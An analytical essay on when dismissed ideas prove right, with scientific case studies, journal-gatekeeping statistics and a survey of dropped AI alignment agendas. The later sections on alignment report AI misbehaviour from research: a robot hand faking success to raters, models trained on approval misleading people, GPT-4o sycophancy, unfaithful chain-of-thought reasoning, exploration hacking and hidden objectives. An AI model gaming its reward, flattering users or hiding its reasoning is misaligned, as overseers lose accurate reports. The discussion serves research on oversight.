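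Geologists were less strict with a rival explanation. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis suggested that strips of land had once joined the continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted this idea, although the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

British physicists revived the idea of continental drift in the 1950s, when they measured the magnetism of old rocks and found that the rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Other researchers then predicted that if new sea floor spreads from ocean ridges while the Earth's magnetic field keeps reversing, the floor should carry magnetic stripes. By 1966 they had confirmed this with data from US Navy-funded surveys.

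Geologists therefore lost up to forty years, though perhaps much less, because the decisive evidence came from surveys made after the Second World War. The harm to Wegener is more certain. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the abuse kept him from getting a professorship at any German university.

### Bacteria as a cause of ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* quotes their rule as "no acid — no ulcer". Some researchers had seen spiral bacteria in human stomachs, including Freedberg and Baron, who presented their findings in 1940. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no such bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers lost interest.

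Probably more than half the population carried the bacterium at the time, so Palmer should have found it in hundreds of samples. Bad luck can't explain a miss on that scale, so something was wrong with his method. Nobody is certain what, but he used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly. The large sample made the wrong answer more convincing. Palmer could have discovered the problem by trying his method on tissue known to contain the bacteria.

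Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the bacteria again in 1979, and he and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, began to study patients. Marshall told The Biomedical Scientist that 12 of their 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria. He then checked the thirteenth patient's records and found that a biopsy had shown the bacteria a year earlier. Later studies found the bacteria in about 92% of patients with duodenal ulcers.

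Warren and Marshall started about 25 years after Palmer's study, and most doctors did not adopt antibiotics as the standard treatment until the 1990s. In the meantime, patients took acid-reducing drugs for years or had surgery for a disease that a short course of antibiotics can often cure. Of the wrong dismissals described here, this one probably harmed patients the most.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

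In the 1960s, some AI researchers built simple neural networks called perceptrons. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that these networks cannot do certain tasks.

The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The perceptron must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so

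w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ

and it must stay off when both inputs are on, so

w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

But two numbers that each exceed θ add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, a second when both are, and a third when the first unit is on and the second is off. It was still unclear whether anyone could train networks with several layers to do useful things. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but they had no proof, and they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Many readers treated this guess as one of their theorems.

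Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy over neural networks that closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s, largely because of backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the weights in every layer. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* was only one cause of the decline in neural network research. Olazaran argues that the official story, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, emerged as researchers who programmed computers with explicit rules came to dominate AI. Papert also disliked the popular version, and in *One AI or Many?*, published on The Daily Papert, he compares it to a fairy tale in which he has been given a part.

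Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks, so the dismissed idea was extremely valuable. It is less clear how much harm the twenty-year delay did. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that useful neural networks would have been unaffordable anyway, because they need a great deal of silicon and early computers worked by using as little of it as possible. If that is right, more research in the 1970s might have produced good training methods sooner, but useful networks would still have had to wait for the hardware.

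### Treatments made from mRNA

Cells use messenger RNA (mRNA) as instructions for making proteins. In principle, a doctor can inject mRNA and have a patient's cells make a vaccine or a missing protein. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent the 1990s trying to make this work. Reviewers repeatedly turned down her grant applications, and the university demoted her in 1995. The reviewers had good reasons for doubt, since mRNA breaks down quickly and often caused inflammation in animals.

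In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that they could prevent most of the inflammatory response by slightly altering one of the building blocks of mRNA. Karikó has said that *Nature* rejected their paper within a day as an incremental contribution. Another journal published it, but few people paid attention at first. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 released in 2020 used this kind of alteration, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

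The rejections delayed her work, but nobody knows how much they delayed the vaccines, which also needed tiny fatty particles to carry the mRNA into cells. Other researchers were still developing those particles. The reviewers were right that ordinary mRNA caused inflammation, but they wrongly assumed that nobody would find a way around it. A funder who had written down "reconsider if someone prevents the inflammation" would have had a reason to return to the idea in 2005.

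### Ideas that scientists were right to drop

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation he called N-rays. He detected them by watching a faint light grow slightly brighter in a dark room. Other French scientists reported seeing the effect, but many physicists abroad could not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism the experiment depended on. The observers kept reporting the same readings. After Wood published his account, most physicists stopped taking N-rays seriously.

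Polywater lasted longer. Soviet chemists reported in the 1960s that water condensed in very thin glass tubes became thick and dense and boiled at a much higher temperature. Western laboratories began studying it too, and some researchers thought it was a new form of water. Around 1970 Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Labs, found that the samples were full of impurities and that their infrared spectrum resembled that of human sweat. Boris Deryagin, the leading Soviet researcher, conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

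In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode, and they measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and physicists pointed out that so much fusion should have given off dangerous numbers of neutrons. Scientists had discredited cold fusion within months, according to Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*

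Speed alone doesn't show whether a dismissal was right. Physicists dropped cold fusion within months, apparently correctly. Geologists argued about continental drift for years and still wrongly rejected it.

| Idea | Main ground for dismissing it | Was the dismissal intuitive? | Did the idea work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Conflict with accepted methods and models | No, it followed years of argument | Yes |
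| Bacteria as a cause of ulcers | A large study whose method missed the bacteria | No, it rested on faulty evidence | Yes |
| Neural networks with several layers | Proofs about simpler networks | Partly, because the proofs did not cover them | Yes |
| mRNA treatments | Inflammation and rapid breakdown | Partly, because reviewers guessed that the problems would last | Yes |
| N-rays | Observers reported them with the prism gone | No, it rested on an experiment | No |
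| Polywater | Impurities explained its properties | No, it rested on chemical analysis | No |
| Cold fusion | Failed replications and missing neutrons | No, it rested on experiments and theory | Apparently not |

Wood and Rousseau each failed to find the effect and also tested an explanation of what the believers had seen. When critics wrongly dismissed an idea, their evidence was about something slightly different: a simpler network, an untreated molecule, or samples in which the bacteria were hard to see. When judging a dismissal, it therefore helps to check whether the evidence concerns the idea itself or a weaker version of it.

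No field in these cases dropped an idea on a few minutes' thought alone. Karikó's rejection by *Nature* comes closest, but it concerned only one paper. Such cases are missing partly because quick private dismissals leave no historical record. The cases here show how scientists can be wrong even after argument and experiment, but they offer little direct evidence about six-minute judgements.

### What it cost to reopen cold fusion

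Google later funded scientists from several North American universities and laboratories to re-examine cold fusion. The project lasted several years and, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*, cost about $10 million. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues (2019) explain that they wanted to check whether the scientific community had judged the idea too early. They found no evidence of cold fusion.

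They did learn other things. By the time they went public, they had produced nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints, according to the University of Maryland. That comes to about $830,000 per paper. Much of the work concerned how metals absorb hydrogen, and Ball thinks a later *Nature* paper vindicated the team's hope of finding useful science there. For that paper, the team fired deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, into palladium. They got about 15% more fusion when they also used electricity to pack deuterium into the metal. The apparatus used vastly more energy than the fusion released, so this was not the effect Pons and Fleischmann had claimed.

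If working cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, the rule that compares p × V with C makes a $10 million trial worth running when its chance of success is more than 1 in 100,000. But the rule assumes that the trial settles the matter, and this project's trial did not. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* quotes the team's view that scepticism is justified but that nobody can rule the effect out without more work. Earlier experimenters had reported extra heat only when the palladium held a very large amount of hydrogen, and Berlinguette says it is difficult to keep the metal in that state long enough for reliable measurements.

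If the project had, say, a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, its failure should lower the estimated probability of cold fusion by only about 30%, for example from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 1,430. Someone who thought the project was worth $10 million beforehand could use almost the same argument to ask for another $10 million. A group that reopens a dismissed idea therefore needs to decide in advance what result would make it stop.

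The failure was easier to accept because the team had chosen experiments that would teach it something about metals and hydrogen even if there was no cold fusion. Thomas Schenkel, one of the lead researchers, said that scientists should look again at areas others have written off, though "not frivolously" and only with new ideas.

### Why the famous cases give no rate

People who defend an unpopular proposal often mention Wegener's theory of continental drift. It shows that scientists sometimes reject a good idea, but not how often. Four such stories could come from 40 dismissed ideas, which would mean that one dismissal in ten was wrong, or from 400,000, which would mean that almost none were.

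This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived some selection. Wegener is famous because he turned out to be right, while thousands of people with wrong theories are forgotten. Lists of vindicated ideas also leave out good ideas that nobody went back to, so we can't use them to judge how common false rejection is.

People also easily confuse the share of dismissed ideas that would have worked with the share of successful ideas that were dismissed. To estimate either share, researchers need a full set of judged cases, including those nobody remembers.

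### Following rejected manuscripts

Scientific journals provide sets of dismissed ideas that can be followed up, because a manuscript that one journal rejects often appears in another. Journals also reject many papers quickly through desk rejection, in which an editor turns a manuscript down without sending it to reviewers. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes this as one editor's decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. When several editors of the same journal screened the same submissions separately, they agreed only modestly.

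Leading journals now desk-reject most submissions. CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026) describes a study of 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. Editors at *Science* rejected about 83% of its submissions without review and accepted 6.1%. Across the two journals, the acceptance rate was 11.6% for authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for those at the least prestigious. The researchers could not tell whether editors favoured famous institutions or those institutions sent better papers.

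In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. Of the rejected manuscripts, 757 were eventually published elsewhere, and the researchers could not trace the other 189 in recognisable form.

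On average, the journals judged well. Chengdu Institute of Biology's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), a summary of the study, notes that manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations. Papers that editors rejected without review also received fewer citations than those they rejected after review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers in the set, 12 of them without review.

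This is weaker evidence against the editors than it looks. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would still have missed all 14 about a third of the time, so the result doesn't show that editors were biased against exceptional papers. It does suggest that they weren't good at spotting them, because if each of the 14 had been three times as likely to get in as the average paper, the journals would have missed them all only about 3% of the time. Editors seem to have been no better at recognizing the best papers when they issued desk rejections. Of the best 14, 86% received at least one desk rejection, compared with about 77% of all the manuscripts.

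Citations are also an imperfect measure of what the editors wanted. Bloom (2014), a BMJ editor, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that the journal looks for work likely to affect clinical practice, not papers that will attract citations. Some of the 14 may have been excellent papers that belonged in another journal.

The two rates were far apart in this study. The journals rejected all 14 of the top papers, but those papers made up only 1.5% of the 946 rejected manuscripts. An editor defending the decisions and a critic attacking them could both cite accurate figures.

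### Journals with better results

Editors did better in two other studies. *Intensive Care Medicine* rejected 485 manuscripts that later appeared elsewhere, nearly all without review. According to *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine*, only 13 of them (about 2.7%) received more than five citations in the following year or so, compared with 80 of the 110 papers the journal published in 2013 (72.7%). The journal had therefore rejected 14% of the 93 papers that passed five citations.

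Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the history of 10,580 papers that had appeared in 146 ecology journals. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to get more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. High-impact papers, defined as the top tenth by citations, were 23% as likely as ordinary papers to have been desk-rejected and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review.

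By this measure, the editors' quick decisions separated the best papers from the rest better than the slower decisions did. Editors may be well placed to develop useful intuition, because they read many manuscripts and can see within a few years which ones other scientists cite. The desk stage may also be easier, since it includes the weakest papers.

Both studies probably make the journals' decisions look better than they were. A paper gets more citations if it appears in a prominent journal, so a rejection can itself lower a paper's citation count and make the editor look right. Paine and Fox also edit journals in their study, and they surveyed only authors who had eventually published, 24% of whom replied. Leaving out unpublished papers may instead make the journals look worse, if most of those papers were poor.

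The editors could also see results, which don't yet exist when a researcher dismisses an untried alignment direction. The editors' mistakes were also easier to undo, because about 80% of the rejected manuscripts in the study by Siler, Lee and Bero were published elsewhere, where other scientists could read and cite them.

### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for papers that other scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. They studied more than 22 million papers across the natural and social sciences, each cited at least once.

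They gave each paper a score, B. On a graph of its yearly citations, they drew a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. Then, for every year up to that peak, they calculated

(citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

and added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year scores 90, which would put it among the top 1% of all the papers.

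Ke and colleagues found that papers fall along a continuous range, with fewer and fewer at the higher scores and no clear boundary between sleeping papers and ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had treated late recognition as a rare exception. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, an early form of a method statisticians now use routinely, did not take off until around 2002. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that questioned quantum mechanics did not take off until 1994, even though Einstein was already famous by 1935.

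Most of the extreme cases owe their late success to people in other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline.

This is evidence of neglect rather than dismissal. The chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman described a way to make graphite oxide in 1958, and citations rose sharply in 2007, after physicists became interested in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Scientists in the 1960s may have had no use for the method and been right to ignore it. The study also can't count useful papers that are still overlooked. It does show that a few years of little attention is weak evidence that an idea is worthless, especially if nobody outside the field has seen it.

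### Risk and reward in novel papers

Reviewers tend to give very novel proposals lower scores, but that alone doesn't show that the reviewers are wrong. To see how novel papers turned out, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed citations to more than 660,000 research articles from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and rated it more novel if the two journals were far apart in subject. About 89% of papers had no new pairs. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

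Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than non-novel ones of being among the 1% most cited, after adjustment for field, number of authors and similar factors. They also had 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth instead of the middle.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited during their first three years, and more likely only from the fourth year. This advantage came entirely from citations in other fields, where their odds of being among the most cited were 95% higher. Within their own field, they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. They also appeared in less prominent journals, with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) about 17% lower than that of comparable papers.

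The slow start also casts doubt on the good results at *Intensive Care Medicine*, because a one-year citation count would miss most of the novel papers that did well later.

Still, these figures don't justify accepting every unusual idea. With 57% higher odds, a highly novel paper had about a 1 in 64 chance of becoming a top paper, compared with about 1 in 100 otherwise, so the great majority did not succeed to that degree. Highly novel papers were also only 1% of the total, so an editor who rejected them all would have lost only about 1.6% of the top papers. Most of the best work combined familiar sources. Wang and colleagues also counted a new combination only if later papers reused it within three years, which leaves out some novel ideas that failed at once.

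Citations may understate the stakes, since a paper with 1,000 citations and a theory that changes a whole science can both count as one top paper. For a field choosing what to fund, the most practical finding may be that specialists were the slowest to see the value of novel work in their own area. Before dropping an unusual proposal, a reviewer could ask someone in a neighbouring field whether they would have a use for it.

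## Alignment directions that were dropped, and what became of them

Alignment has no equivalent of the records journals keep of rejected manuscripts. The closest substitute is the "Graveyard" section of *Appendices to the live agendas*, which lists 17 directions that seemed dead in 2023. The appendices supplement the first of the annual reviews that Arb Research now runs. The reviewers wrote the list before anyone knew which directions would recover, so it avoids the survivorship bias in stories like Wegener's.

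The table follows each entry through *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, whose coverage ends in November 2025. "Only the name lapsed" means people continued similar work under another label.

| Entry in the 2023 list | State in late 2025 | Why it lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning (inferring everything people value) | Absorbed into narrower work on learning rewards | Theoretical objections |
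| A team of young researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Inactive | Abandoned after trial |
| Provably beneficial AI | Renamed assistance games | Only the name lapsed |
| HCH (a person who can consult endless copies of themselves) | Inactive | Not known |
| Iterated amplification (many calls to a weak AI train a stronger one) | Absorbed into AI-written critiques | Only the name lapsed |
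| Debate | Revived | Partly abandoned after trial |
| Market-making (an AI predicts what a person will believe after hearing every argument) | Inactive | Not known |
| Logical inductors | Inactive | Main result complete |
| Impact measures | Absorbed into theory about power-seeking | Partly abandoned after trial |
| Quantilizers | Absorbed into mild optimisation | Few people |
| Redwood Research's interpretability work | Inactive there | Abandoned after trial |
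| Robots that communicate their objectives | Inactive | Not known |
| Aligning narrowly superhuman models | Renamed scalable oversight | Only the name lapsed |
| Automated interpretability | Revived | Not known |
| Oracle AI (AI that only answers questions) | Absorbed into work on language models | Only the name lapsed |
| Tool AI (AI that people use like an instrument) | Absorbed into work on language models | Only the name lapsed |
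| EleutherAI's alignment assistants | Continued by other groups | Not known |

Two years later, 11 of the 17 directions marked "inactive" had a recognisable successor. The label was therefore a poor guide to whether an idea was finished, partly because five of the directions had changed little except their names.

No entry is known to have been dismissed quickly, since an idea had to attract some work to get on the list. It is unknown why five of the entries were dropped, and quick judgements may have played a part.

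The labels come from one team, which put question marks after two of the entries. According to its *Methodology*, the team also rearranged its categories in 2025, grouping agendas more by type of solution and less by who leads them. What counts as a successor is also a matter of judgement, and a stricter reader would count fewer than 11.

A successor's existence also doesn't mean the idea works. The 2024 review reports a complaint that its sheer length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress, and warns that "activity is not the same as progress".

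At least two of the successors to the dropped directions grew in 2026. That April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which descends from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to practise on narrowly superhuman models. Automated researchers like these also go well beyond the assistants that EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had hoped to build.

### Old ideas that better models made workable

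Automated interpretability means having a computer both propose and check explanations of what the parts of a network do. This requires a model that can read many examples and describe what they have in common. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

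The reviewers put the idea in the Graveyard later that year. By the end of 2024, EleutherAI had applied a similar method to millions of features, and Transluce, a new group of about six people, was building public tools for it. In 2025, Arb Research gave such work its own entry, "AI explanations of AIs", and listed five outputs.

Research on checking a model's written reasoning recovered even faster. The 2024 review listed Anthropic's version, "externalised reasoning oversight", among agendas with no public outputs that year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon released similar models. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs on monitoring chains of thought and estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time staff work on it.

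Better models have given researchers much more written reasoning to read, but they still disagree about whether it is accurate enough to rely on. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of those cases.

Quantilizers needed something that language models now partly provide. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it will pick a disastrous action if the estimate is wrong in that one place. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed choosing less aggressively. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

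expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from ordinary actions ÷ q

Suppose ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary actions, ranked by estimated value, causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. This limit holds even if the estimates are badly wrong.

When Taylor's paper was published in 2016, nobody had a good general-purpose distribution of human actions. A language model trained on human text is a rough one, and generating 100 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one works roughly like a quantilizer with q set to 1%. But in 2024 Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that staying close to such a model may not keep a very capable system safe, because the model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations it must assign some probability to strange behaviour, and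 a strong optimiser can exploit that.

Few people worked on the idea in the meantime. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents a related approach in which an agent tries to meet a target instead of getting as much as possible. Its researchers took this up because they thought too few others were working on non-maximising designs. They had almost no funding and relied on interns and students.

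By 2025 the review listed 10 to 50 people working on mild optimisation, the broader category that includes quantilizers, with Google DeepMind as the funder. We can infer little about quantilizers from that growth, because DeepMind's main contribution is a different method, called MONA. It rewards an AI for each step according to whether an overseer approves of it, so the AI gains nothing by setting up a trick that only works several steps later.

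Research on assistance games recovered with less help from language models. In an assistance game, an AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows. Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the action only if it is good. The AI therefore has a reason to let the person switch it off.

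Critics reply that this reason disappears once the AI has learned all it can about the person's goal, even if it has learned the wrong thing. The example also assumes the person decides correctly. A better implementation would not resolve these objections to relying on the method with very capable systems.

The practical difficulty was that researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the player could have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They adapted the planning method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, and in tests the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. The reviewers had put "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in the Graveyard in 2023, but a year later they summarised current work on assistance games as an effort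 to steer AI research "towards provably beneficial systems".

Impact measures have not had a similar revival. They penalise an AI for side effects it was not told to avoid. In Alex Turner's version, the penalty for an action is the average change in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase and seizing control of a factory would both change that ability. The method worked in small simulated worlds in 2019 and 2020, but "doing nothing" is much harder to define for an assistant that answers millions of people a day. Turner moved on to other approaches. The 2023 list gave "power aversion" as the successor, but the same appendix described the state of that research as unknown.

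### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They argued that, in theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle much harder questions by watching two strong debaters, since each would attack the weakest step in the other's argument. They tested this with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two AI systems took turns revealing pixels in support of rival answers, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time.

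Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue about anything difficult, so researchers used people as debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem in these experiments, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps, and neither debater would know where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

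Two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues were also discouraging. People read short arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, and the arguments did not help them choose the correct answer.

By late 2023 the reviewers said debate was "now called" critiques and externalised reasoning oversight. Around the same time, Julian Michael and colleagues published a more successful experiment with human debaters, who could read a story that the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer.

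Language models then became good enough to replace human debaters. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar reading task and found that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Judges also answered more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. Later that year, a Google DeepMind team tested more kinds of question, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of question, but they did clearly better than when answering alone only if the debaters could read something the judge could not.

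These results did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate to address it. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives a probability for each. The second AI no longer has to find the mistake, because it can spread its doubt over the smaller claims. The researchers proved that this works if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, a condition that real arguments may not always meet.

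*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. One requirement is that the debaters do not exploration hack, that is, avoid a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. The paper proposes testing for this by looking for contexts in which a model would answer the same question differently. According to a summary of the paper, the plan covers an AI that does alignment research inside a company and is not extremely superhuman. It also assumes that a few mistakes would be acceptable, so it would not cover a system that could cause a disaster with a single action.

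The sketch fits a wider plan at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its alignment team breaks promising research agendas into the steps of a safety argument, looks for gaps, and hopes to turn those gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science. Under this plan, an objection like Barnes and Christiano's becomes a research problem instead of a reason to drop the whole approach.

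Models could not argue in 2018, but this reason for dismissing debate had weakened greatly by 2024. The doubt about whether truth would always have the advantage in a debate was better founded, and stronger models did not remove it. Theorists who kept working on that problem made progress.

Some newer work combines ideas from the 2023 list. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* proposes building slightly superhuman quantilizers and training them through debate. In a test on handwritten digits, its version of debate reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a single adviser. Like the 2018 experiment, this was only a pilot on a very easy problem.

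### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is a useful comparison because it went from doubtful idea to standard practice. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a second network, the reward model, to give each clip a score r, so that

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(r of A) ÷ (e^(r of A) + e^(r of B))

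If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people prefer A to B 73% of the time. The robot then practised to get high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, though nobody had written down a definition of a backflip.

The same project produced an early example of the main objection. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the raters as if it had succeeded. Many alignment researchers concluded that the method would break down once people could no longer judge a system's work. Christiano agreed, but he saw the method as a first step towards others, such as amplification and debate.

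In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and almost every large AI developer adopted some form of it. The method was far more useful with language models because they had already learned much about what people ask for, and a modest amount of feedback could bring this out.

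Later evidence has also supported the original objection. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval for their answers to difficult reading and programming questions. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

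Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in everyday work with newer models. The models seem to be improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially when it is hard for people to check. Having another copy of the model review the work helps only to a point. This is one group's experience, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training on approval.

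Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally that even a perfect description of what developers want would not guarantee a model that satisfies it, because training uses limited data, imperfect networks and imperfect optimisation. They also think nobody can fully capture human preferences in a formal objective. If they are right, collecting more feedback will reduce some errors but won't remove the problem.

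The quick intuition that human feedback could not align superhuman systems may well be correct. But a funder who rejected the method for that reason would have missed one of the field's most useful techniques and had less evidence about how training on approval goes wrong.

### Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders

In two areas of interpretability, early enthusiasm turned out to be the quick judgement that needed checking. Contrast-consistent search, the method Leong praised for its simplicity, came out in December 2022. Across six language models, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. If its probe gives a statement the probability p₁ and the statement's negation the probability p₂, training minimises

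(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

A probe that detects truth gets a very low loss. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proved that a probe can also reach the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the text. It only has to give the statement a 1 and its negation a 0 when the text has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports an experiment on contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a model represents as true. One of two random words, such as "banana", was added to the end of each example. The method often learned to detect which word had been added and ignored whether the answer was true. It therefore finds whatever property stands out most in the model's activations, which may not be truth.

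Better models alone do not fix this, since a more capable model represents more properties that the probe could find. Researchers have tried to remove distracting properties before training the probe, and the 2025 review still lists a software package for the method. It also estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 40 people work on extracting hidden knowledge by any method, so work on the goal has continued after the technique was dropped.

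Sparse autoencoders attracted far more work. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large set. Training minimises

(error in reconstructing the activations)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

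where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept.

The first results looked very good. In October 2023 Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features, many of them understandable to people, from a small model with 512 neurons in the layer it studied. In May 2024 it extracted up to 34 million from a version of Claude. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

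Researchers could see that the features looked meaningful, but comparing them with simpler tools took longer. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used features to classify text on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders twice on the same data with different random starting points. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched between the two runs, so the features were not simply a list of the concepts in the network.

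In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team led by Nanda published its own negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including in kinds of conversation absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, while probes built on the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar conversations. The team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research, though it still thought sparse autoencoders could be useful for exploring what a model has learned.

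Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders that way with some success. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. OpenAI researchers later used one to find features that become more active when a model trained on bad advice begins to misbehave more broadly.

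The estimated staff working on these methods rose from 10–50 in the 2024 review to 50–100 in the 2025 review. The 2025 review also lists 44 outputs, despite the negative results. Some of this work probably began before those results, and some was meant to fix the methods' faults. Counting papers would still give a very misleading impression of how the evidence had changed.

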